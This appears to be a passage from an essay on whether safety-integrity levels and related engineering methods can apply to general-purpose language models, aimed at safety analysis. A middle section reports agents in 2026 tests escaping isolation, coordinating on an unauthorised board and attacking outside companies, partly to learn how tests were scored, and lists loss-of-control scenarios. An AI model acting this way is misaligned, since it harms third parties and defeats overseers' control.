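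Some of the twenty predictions have held up well. One is that programmers will trust the model too much and stop checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Another is that the model will suggest flawed code that ends up in safety-critical systems. Together they describe the engineer who installs the specimen's shutdown code without reviewing it.

The grades did not last as well as the list of hazards. For the use of Codex to build aerospace or weapons systems, the team rated severity at 1, the worst, and probability at E, improbable, because the model was too weak. Under their table, a 1E hazard was acceptable with management review. If the probability rises one step to D, senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk, and at C operations must stop. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that this risk might grow as the model improved.

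The team also assumed that people would use Codex through an API or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to a programmer, so the model's output would have consequences only if a person acted on it. None of the twenty hazards involves a model that carries out commands itself.

### Control diagrams for one use at a time

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the way the parts of a system control one another, including hazards that arise when no part has broken. Analysts state the losses they want to prevent, draw a boundary around the system, and diagram who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow from not giving it, giving it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. They then work out what could cause each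 harmful case.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE. They tried it on a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image platforms, drawing three control diagrams for each case.

The image platforms are the case most like a general-purpose model. Rismani and colleagues had trouble listing the platforms' uses because people can use one for almost anything. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew the boundary around one output, a storyboard that an artist makes for a video and then publishes.

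That choice determined which losses they found. Loss of life or injury is first on the list for both medical systems. The six losses for the image platform are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. If they had followed someone who used the same platform to draw assembly instructions for a ladder, they would have found injury too. Rismani and colleagues accept that their guideline can't force an analyst to be exhaustive, and say its value is in making omissions visible to others.

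Two other teams have applied STPA to loss of control, the possibility that people will become unable to direct or stop an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of prompts for finding its causes. They tested the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that monitors chat messages with AI agents, which are models that act through tools with little supervision. The prompts cover one simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, and the team left systems with multiple AI agents for later work.

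*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, analyzes an imagined AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software, with safeguards reconstructed from public documents. Its diagram has three controllers: a safety team, an engineer and the agent. The analysis lists six losses, eight hazards and about 250 scenarios in which something goes wrong. A language model drafted the scenarios, and a separate copy sorted them into about 30 types. In one type, the safety team sees that it must shut an agent down, but approval takes so long that the order comes too late.

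Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents. They declined to rank the hazards they found because nobody outside the companies has data on how often these occur. Without frequencies, analysts can't derive a SIL from the scenarios, but a developer could still use them to decide which safeguards to build.

In all these studies, the analysts chose the use before they began. STPA is good at finding how a known use can go wrong, and the PHASE team showed that it can cover social harms as well as injuries. But a provider will not learn from STPA which uses to analyse.

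### A checklist without a context

The AI Standards Lab, a group that drafts text for standards writers, instead specified no context. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue sources of risk in general-purpose AI, from training data through testing and deployment to effects on society. Each entry has a title and a neutral description. One entry describes organisations that share data without adequate documentation, so that the recipient misjudges the data's limits.

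Gipiškis and colleagues offer the catalogue as a checklist that makes developers less likely to overlook something. They state that it is not exhaustive and leave each developer to judge how likely and severe each risk is in its own situation.

Khlaaf criticizes such collections of harms in general because they do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is there, or how anyone would find it. The objection is fair if someone tries to derive an integrity level from a checklist. A provider could work through every entry and still not know whether parents ask its model about painkillers. But the checklist doesn't need that information for its stated purpose, which is to prompt people who will do their own analysis.

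### What people ask ChatGPT

A provider with a product on the market can count uses instead of imagining them. The largest published counts come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduced a 2025 study of consumer use that the company's researchers conducted with the Harvard economist David Deming. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and used an automated classifier to sort the messages by topic.

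OpenAI now publishes a regular series called Signals, based on a monthly sample of one million messages from adults on the consumer plans (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). The table gives the main shares. The study's shares come from a Dutch-language summary, Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken*, and the 2026 share for coding comes from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

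| Topic | Study, 2025 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice, including how-to questions and tutoring | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 20.2% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 4.6% |

These categories are stable and cover most of the traffic, but the list is short because the categories are broad. A question about a child's medicine dose could count as practical advice or as seeking information, and so could a question about pasta sauce.

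Even for broad categories, the numbers depend on how OpenAI counts. The study put seeking information at 24 percent in mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3 percent for June 2025. Both used the same classifier instructions but sampled and averaged messages differently. Search Engine Journal found no explanation of the gap. If estimates for a category that makes up a fifth of all traffic can differ by almost six points, an estimate for one question in 100,000 deserves much less trust.

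More detailed usage data suggest that a list of uses that was complete at release would have gaps a year later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. On average, the ten most common activities fell from 56.0 percent of a country's classified work messages in early 2025 to 51.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so people are spreading their use over more activities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) likewise reports that people use the product for a broader range of tasks over time.

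These counts leave out much use. Signals excludes business accounts and OpenAI's current coding agent, which reuses the name Codex. It covers consumer plans, so it would also miss companies that call a model through an API. In the specimen, a survey like this would probably include the parent but miss the carmaker, and it would miss the engineer if he worked through his company's account. If the provider published the weights, other people would run copies whose traffic it never sees.

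A provider also cannot rely on another provider's list of uses. Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming makes up 36 percent of use for Anthropic's Claude and 4.2 percent for ChatGPT. A developer whose customers were mostly programmers would be badly misled if it used ChatGPT's figures to decide how much effort to spend on shutdown code.

### Uses too rare to sample

The specimen shows how much a sample of one million can miss. The figures are illustrative, with each conversation counted as one message. At the earlier rate of one conversation in 100,000, a monthly sample contains about ten questions about a child's medicine, though chance variation will usually put the number between four and 17. That is enough for the provider to learn that parents ask about this.

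Suppose amateur divers ask how soon they can fly home after a dive, where a mistake can be fatal, and these questions make up one conversation in ten million. The specimen would answer 1,000 of them a week. A monthly sample would miss them nine times out of ten. After a year, the specimen would have answered 52,000, and there would still be a 30 percent chance that the provider had never seen one in its monthly samples.

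The provider could analyse more of its traffic automatically, but it would still have to decide what counts as a separate use. One of the 165 work activities is "Getting information", which could cover an office junior asking for a shop's opening hours and a plant operator asking for the pressure limit of a vessel. If the provider grades each activity by its most dangerous use, nearly every activity gets the highest grade. If it divides the activities until every entry has a single severity, divers get their own entry, as does every other small group with a dangerous hobby, and the list has no obvious end.

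A provider could list harms instead of uses. People find new things to ask every month, but a wrong answer can kill the person who asked in fairly few ways, such as poisoning, electric shock, falls and untreated illness. A provider that had not listed "flying after diving" as a use might still have listed "doing something dangerous on bad medical advice" as a harm. Listing harms helps if a model is graded by its worst use, because only the highest level that any use requires matters. The specimen would be SIL 3 with or without the divers, unless their question needed SIL 4. Listing harms helps little if the grade is based on aggregate exposure, which depends on how many divers there are.

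### Agents that left their tests

Events in July 2026 cast some doubt on such lists. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and between 11 and 13 July agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

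METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

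On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

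A list of foreseeable uses would have included this one, because the developers had chosen to test their models' hacking skills and set up the tests. But they had not prevented a model from doing something else during those tests. In the divers' case, by contrast, the provider did not foresee the use, but the model fails in an ordinary way, by giving a wrong number.

Much of what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face matches the lists in a June paper by Carlucci and colleagues, although they had modelled engineers' use of a coding agent rather than a test of hacking skills.

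| July 2026 | In the lists of Carlucci and colleagues, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents acted outside the test | Escape from restricted environments, which developers had already acknowledged |
| Agents shared messages on an unauthorised board | Communication between copies to get round limits on each one |
| Agents attacked a company that was not part of the task | Commands that go beyond the assigned task |
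| OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | Oversight slower than the agents' work |
| An outside company suffered the break-in | No such loss; all six fall on the developer |

The match has some value, but some entries are so general that they would fit almost any incident. "Commands that go beyond the assigned task", for example, does not mention Hugging Face. The last row is a real gap, which arose because the analysts stopped at the edge of the developer's organisation and left harm to society for a higher level of analysis. The team also dropped a scenario in which information leaked out as a side effect of ordinary work, because it seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In July a safeguard of that general kind, the isolation of the agents, failed. Analysts should keep a scenario on the list until someone has tested the control that is expected to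 stop it.

The July attack undermines a grade in the specimen that looked safe. The limerick got no grade, which is right for a chat window that can only show text. But if the same request goes to a version of the model with access to a company's network, the harm depends on what the model can reach, and a list of requests no longer limits that harm. The provider can restore the limit by restricting the tools, accounts and connections available for each use. It would also have to include its own tests in the list.

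Guidewords help analysts find this kind of failure. An analyst who applied "other than" to the function "attack the practice targets" would arrive at "attacks some other target" within minutes. No guideword would have led an analyst to the divers, because nobody had written down their use.

### A list fixed before release

Providers could find out how good their lists are by writing one down and waiting. None of the analysts above published a list before release and scored it against later use. Such a trial could run as follows:

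1. Before release, the provider lists the uses it expects, each with a grade, and the actions it expects the model never to take. It gives the list to an outside auditor, who keeps a dated copy.
2. For a year, the auditor draws random samples from the chat app, the API and business accounts. Reviewers who can't see the grades mark each conversation as listed or unlisted.
3. The auditor adds what random samples miss, from complaints, incident reports and an automated search for conversations that could lead to serious harm.
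4. Safety engineers grade each unlisted use. They record separately the cases in which the use was on the list but the model did something nobody had expected.

For the worst-use view, the most important result is how many unlisted uses rank above every listed one. If auditors find none in a year of searching, the provider's maximum was right, even if the list missed many other uses. If they are still finding them at the same rate at the end of the year as at the start, the list does not establish a maximum, and a default tier or a refusal to grade becomes the better answer. For the aggregate view, the auditors would instead add up the traffic and injuries from unlisted uses.

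Random samples alone could not show that the list includes every use that could kill. If reviewers read 300,000 conversations and found no unlisted use of this kind, they could say with 95 percent confidence that such uses make up less than one conversation in 100,000. With the specimen's traffic, that could still mean almost 100,000 conversations a week. Lowering that limit to 100 a week would mean checking 300 million conversations, which only a machine could do, and the machine would need testing on uses that nobody had thought of. Reviewers would therefore rely mainly on the search through complaints and incidents, which would favour harms that people notice and report.

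A provider can also have two teams list serious uses separately before release, then use the overlap to estimate how many both teams missed. Rismani and colleagues recommend comparing lists from different analysts for a similar reason. Suppose one team finds 60 serious uses, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found 40 of the first team's 60, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all serious uses, there are 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, so the provider should staff one with pharmacists, electricians and diving instructors rather than use its own engineers for both.

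OpenAI could run a rough version of the trial now. It presumably still has the full list of hazards from 2022, and it has had four years to see how people use models that write code. The list was not a forecast of every use, and the models have changed a great deal, so a miss would not prove much by itself. But if the company published the list and marked which hazards had occurred, which had not, and which serious incidents were missing from it, others would have a first measurement of how far ahead hazards can be listed.

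## Whether any evidence could show that a model meets a high level

If the provider settles its list of uses and concludes, as in the earlier calculation, that answers about children's medicines need SIL 3, it then has to show that the specimen meets that level. For a pressure trip, an engineer would combine failure records for the hardware with the development methods that IEC 61508 prescribes for software at that level. The provider can analyze the computers that run the specimen like any others, but it can't apply the software methods to the weights, because IEC wrote those methods for code that people write from a specification.

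### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 grades software techniques for each SIL, from highly recommended to not recommended. Its table on software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and gives the same grades to systems that reconfigure themselves while running. A developer may still use either technique by giving a reason that the assessor accepts.

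Fault correction means only that a running system detects a failure in one of its parts and works out a remedy. Braband and Schäbe quote IEC's explanation, which describes AI that corrects faults using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". That description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s much better than a model trained on text. Braband and Schäbe conclude that IEC was objecting to a control system that changes itself unpredictably after a fault. They argue that AI doing part of a controller's normal work is a feature of the controller, not a reaction to a fault.

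Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read the entry more broadly. They write that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, because AI can make it harder to achieve a simple, predictable design that engineers can test against its specification. They find the same strictness in the standards for trains, process plants and machinery derived from IEC 61508. In their view, the car industry's ISO 26262 allows AI only because the standard does not mention AI.

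The wording supports the narrow reading, but a developer's experience would be closer to the broad one, because the rest of the tables are also hard to satisfy. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reviews them. Many techniques, such as black-box testing and configuration management, apply to AI without modification. Coding standards suit the library code that runs a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

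Tracing each design decision back to a requirement also fails if nobody can write the requirement completely. The report's example is a system that must detect every pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. IEC is reviewing the entry on fault correction for a future edition, but even if IEC deleted it, the developer of a SIL 3 function would need substitutes for all these methods.

### Usage levels and technology classes

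TR 5469 gives a scheme for deciding when AI may be used in connection with a safety function. It assigns each use of AI a usage level based on the AI's role. The last column here applies these levels to the specimen.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The model alone decides whether the driver's seat may move |
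| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | The model reports possible sensor faults to a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The engineer's shutdown code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | The model summarises test results for the plant's staff |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The model requests seat movements and a separate controller can refuse them |
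| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Radio commands on a separate system |

The table doesn't cover the parent's question, because the scheme applies to AI in or around an electronic safety system and the chat app isn't such a system.

The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards leave gaps, but engineers can identify further methods that close them. For Class III, the committee knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in 2024, so a Class III component cannot be accepted at levels A1 to C. At level D, any class is acceptable because the isolation protects the safety function.

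A neural network can contain parts that belong to different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a deep learning model, more likely to be Class II or III, built on C++ libraries in Class I. The specimen's class would also depend on its job. If the job is choosing one command from a list, Class II is plausible, because a team can write the requirement, collect requests and mark each choice right or wrong.

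Open conversation looks more like Class III, judging by the problems TR 5469 lists. Machine learning has no specification before training, because the training data takes its place. Engineers can't check the safeguard against each risk separately, since examples added to reduce one risk can change the model's behaviour on another. Tests that follow a program's internal structure don't help either, because the structure of the weights doesn't match that of the problem.

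TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. In 2025 this was still a draft, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### Counting failure-free trials

A provider might leave aside the methods and try to prove the failure rate directly, by testing. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, the provider needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent:

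n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The provider therefore needs about 30,000 trials to show a rate of one in ten thousand, and about three billion to show one in a billion. The table assumes that a pharmacist takes three minutes to mark each answer.

| Claim about dangerous dose answers | Failure-free trials | Marking time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 500 (parents usually check the leaflet) | 1,500 | 75 hours |
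| Below 1 in 5,000 (parents follow every answer) | 15,000 | 750 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 (the weakest SIL 4 claim) | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| Below 1 in 52,000 (one death a year among all users) | 156,000 | 7,800 hours |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 150 million hours |

The specimen model can accumulate hours of use much more easily than a single machine can. According to Braband and Schäbe, accepting a SIL 4 system on operating experience alone takes 300 million failure-free hours, which a single machine would need about 34,000 years to accumulate. If a conversation lasts six minutes, people use the specimen model for a billion hours every week. However, competent people have checked few of the answers it gave in that time.

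A large company could support the claim of one in 5,000. The work would take one pharmacist about five months. If the provider updates the model monthly and has to repeat the work each time, it would need five pharmacists every month.

But the model would have to be much better than claimed to be likely to pass. A model that gave one dangerous answer in 5,000 would get through 15,000 trials without one only 5 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one in 140,000. If the test produced one dangerous answer, the provider could still support the claim by extending the test to about 24,000 trials. If it retrained the model to remove the error, it would have to restart the count from zero.

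Marking a model's outputs cannot provide enough evidence for the strictest targets. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the classic form of this argument about flight software in the early 1990s. Testing software long enough to show a failure rate near one in a billion hours is infeasible. Running several separately written versions and comparing their outputs does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

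Aircraft makers avoid this problem by starting with strong confidence from another source. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95 percent sure a system has no faults, a period without failure supports a prediction of about ten times as many further failure-free hours. Testing alone supports only an even chance of going the same period again without failure. A new aircraft type might need to fly 100,000 hours safely in its first year, when few are in service, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to predict that. The first year's record then supports a prediction for the second year, when more aircraft are flying.

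The specimen's provider could copy the gradual release, beginning with a few thousand users. It can't claim the tenfold multiplier, because that depends on the 95 percent, which comes from examining how engineers designed and built the system. Bloomfield and Rushby see little prospect of that for trained models, whose builders have limited control over what the models learn and little ability to inspect it.

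### Which trials count

The arithmetic holds only if testers draw the trials at random from the operational profile, which describes the inputs a system will receive and how often each will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test setup must reproduce the real environment, whoever marks the results must be right, and the future must resemble the past. They point out that the usual benchmarks for AI are not statistically valid tests in this sense.

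A small error in the profile can invalidate the result of a large test. Suppose the specimen gives a dangerous answer to one dose question in 1,000 when the child has already taken a cold remedy containing the same drug, and to one in 100,000 otherwise. If testers assume that 1 percent of the children have taken the remedy, they will calculate an overall rate of about one in 50,000. If the real share in winter is 10 percent, the same model's rate is about one in 9,200. Rewording the same 100 questions 300 times would not produce 30,000 independent trials, because the model would tend to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong.

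For a use that already exists, the provider can draw trials from its own traffic. A carmaker can record how drivers speak to a prototype. At first release neither has any traffic from the new model, so they must use a profile from an older product and assume that people will ask the same things. The release itself can also change the profile, since parents who come to trust the app may ask it about sicker children.

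No such profile exists for the model as a whole, because the mix of inputs depends on which integrators buy access and what they build. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a general-purpose model may need less assurance than an aircraft, which could make the number of tests feasible. It would still be hard to write broad enough tests when nobody knows the applications. A provider could therefore count trials to support a claim about dose questions in its own app, but not a claim that the model is SIL 3 for every use.

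### Whether a SIL claim suits a model

Even a perfect test only measures a model's failure rate, which may be too high for the level. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, compared models' failure rates with such limits. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that models for common classification tasks got between one case in ten and one in 1,000 wrong, even after developers had applied many of the usual remedies.

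Those figures are old, and newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks. But the failure rates in the more recent tests described earlier are still far above the 0.02 percent limit for dose answers. They range from 4.4 percent for attacks on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers to 29.2 percent for the simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, without its cyber classifiers, attacked targets outside its task.

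The testers deliberately chose hard cases, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The gap is too wide to ignore, but only marked answers to the questions parents normally ask could show how far the specimen would be from SIL 3 in ordinary use.

It is fair to hold a model to a hardware target even though IEC sets no failure rate for software. IEC lets developers claim the target for software because its methods are supposed to make faults rare. If tests show that a model fails once in 1,000 demands, its developers cannot justify a claim of one in 10,000 by having followed the methods.

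Another reply is that an error on one input isn't necessarily a failure of the function. A car's camera captures a stop sign in many frames, so a model that misses one frame in twenty may still detect nearly every sign. This argument holds when the misses are unrelated, but they often aren't. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path.

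Adler and Klaes's deeper objection to extending the SIL tables to AI is that IEC does not state how much any technique in the tables reduces the chance of failure. A committee writing a SIL 3 column for machine learning would therefore have no measure of how effective its new techniques had to be.

They would replace the tables with an assurance case for each system. The developer would first argue that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, and that the design limits the consequences of the model's errors. It would then argue that it had reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability meets a numerical target. Supporting that last claim still requires the trial counts, so an assurance case changes how the developer presents the evidence but not how much a strict target requires. Experts at the project's workshop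 also worried that two auditors might judge the same case differently, and that few people know both safety engineering and data science.

Braband and Schäbe think that a SIL claim is possible in principle if the model gets a share of the permitted failures. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, so they give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. The algorithm can go wrong because the two groups overlap, and because it learned their averages and spreads from a limited sample:

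0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

Here α is the chance of a dangerous misclassification, and γ allows for the chance that the sample was misleading. SIL 4 allows a total of 0.0001. With the same split, γ would be 0.0000125, so the developers would need almost 99.999 percent confidence in what they learned from the sample.

Braband and Schäbe could do this calculation because they assumed that both groups follow a normal distribution, and they call the example academic. Nobody knows the equivalent distribution for parents' questions. Counting trials doesn't require that assumption, but the trials must be representative.

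Braband and Schäbe offer a slightly harder problem as a research challenge. A developer has two groups of points on a plane, does not know what process generated them, and must make a safety argument for a program that separates them. They argue that if engineers can't do this under assumptions they can check, they can't use at least some kinds of AI algorithm for safety.

### Grading a guard instead of the model

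These researchers disagree about SIL claims, but they largely agree on an alternative, which is to rely on a simpler component for safety. Braband and Schäbe suggest a conventional system that holds the necessary SIL, checks the AI's decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. Adler and Klaes want safeguards in the design before anyone argues about the model's failure rate.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the fullest reasoning. The methods available for a foundation model, such as random testing and red teaming, provide very low confidence. A guard is useful when checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, operators can keep a nuclear reactor safe by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling everything that happens in the core.

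The guard must observe what it needs without relying on AI. For example, a drone flown by AI can have a conventional navigation system that turns it back at the edge of its permitted airspace. Engineers can assure that guard in the ordinary way, whatever the AI does. If a guard has to recognise pedestrians, it needs AI perception of its own, and Bloomfield and Rushby would not count it as assured.

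Weaker guards are still useful in front of a strong one. Nuclear plants commonly have a control system, a limitation system that steps in when the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system assured to the required level. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. People using a product would soon reject a guard that intervened constantly.

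### The seat controller and the dose calculator

The driver's seat in the carmaker's assistant suits this approach well. The controller that locks the seat while the car is moving reads a wheel-speed sensor, applies one rule and does not need to process speech. A team can specify the controller in one sentence and develop it to ASIL C with the normal methods. The model's mistakes then determine how often the controller has to block a request, which puts the model at usage level C.

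Cruise control is harder to guard. A guard can cap how sharply the car accelerates by using the car's own sensors. To block a command for 110 kilometres an hour in a town, it has to detect that the car is in a town, using an accurate map and position or a camera that reads signs. A guard that blocks commands also can't help when the model does nothing, as in the test where a model declined a driver's request to stop. The ordinary brake pedal has to cover that failure.

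The calculation in the parent's question is easy to check. If a single dose should not exceed 15 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for a ten-kilogram child is 150 milligrams. If the specimen recommends five millilitres of syrup, the dose is 120 milligrams at one common strength and 250 at another. A few lines of ordinary code could reject the 250-milligram dose if it were given the child's weight, the strength of the syrup and what else the child had taken.

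In a chat, those facts are scattered through a tired parent's messages or missing. Extracting them takes a language model, so the guard would depend on the same kind of component that it guards. The parent can't do the checking either, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, a lay person is unlikely to be able to verify an explanation from an "AI doctor".

One solution they suggest for vehicles is to change the product until a strong guard becomes possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track does not need to recognise cyclists. Similarly, the provider could stop the specimen from answering dose questions in free text and open a form instead. The parent would scan the barcode on the packet and enter the child's weight and any earlier doses, and conventional code would calculate the dose or send the parent to a pharmacist. Engineers could assure that code as they would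 any other medical calculator, although parents could still enter the wrong weight.

The form works only if the app detects dose questions. A parent who writes "she's still burning up, is another spoonful ok" mentions neither a medicine nor a dose. The component that routes questions to the form is therefore a statistical model with its own failure rate.

### Failures that the model and guard share

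Suppose the router misses one dose question in 100, and the specimen gives a dangerous answer to one in 50 of the missed questions. Multiplying the two rates gives one dangerous answer in 5,000 dose questions, which just meets the limit calculated for dose answers. But the questions the router misses are probably the vague and unusual ones, which the specimen is also more likely to get wrong. If it gives a dangerous answer to one in ten of them, the combined rate is one in 1,000, five times the limit.

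Engineers have a standard allowance for this problem when they duplicate hardware. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner, such as a flood or a mistake in calibration. If two components each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is one in 1,000, two independent components would both fail once in a million demands. If β is 5 percent, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, almost always from a shared cause. For hardware, β is commonly a few percent, and engineers estimate it from experience with features such as physical separation and different manufacturers.

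No comparable experience exists for a language model and its guard. If the guard is a second copy of the specimen, β is close to one and the guard adds almost no protection. A guard from another company would probably do better, but both companies may have trained their models on much of the same public text, including wrong advice about medicines. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but they see no feasible way to show that the components fail independently, because this would take the same impossible amount of testing as the strict target.

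The provider would face this problem even at the modest level of the dose question. To show that the specimen fails on fewer than one in 50 of the questions the router misses, it needs 149 missed questions with safe answers. If the router misses one question in 100, the provider has to examine about 14,900 dose questions to find them, nearly as many as the 15,000 it would need to test the whole app. Adding a statistical guard can make the app safer, but it does not much reduce the testing needed to prove that safety. The seat controller avoids this testing because engineers can read its one rule and establish that it works whatever the model requests.
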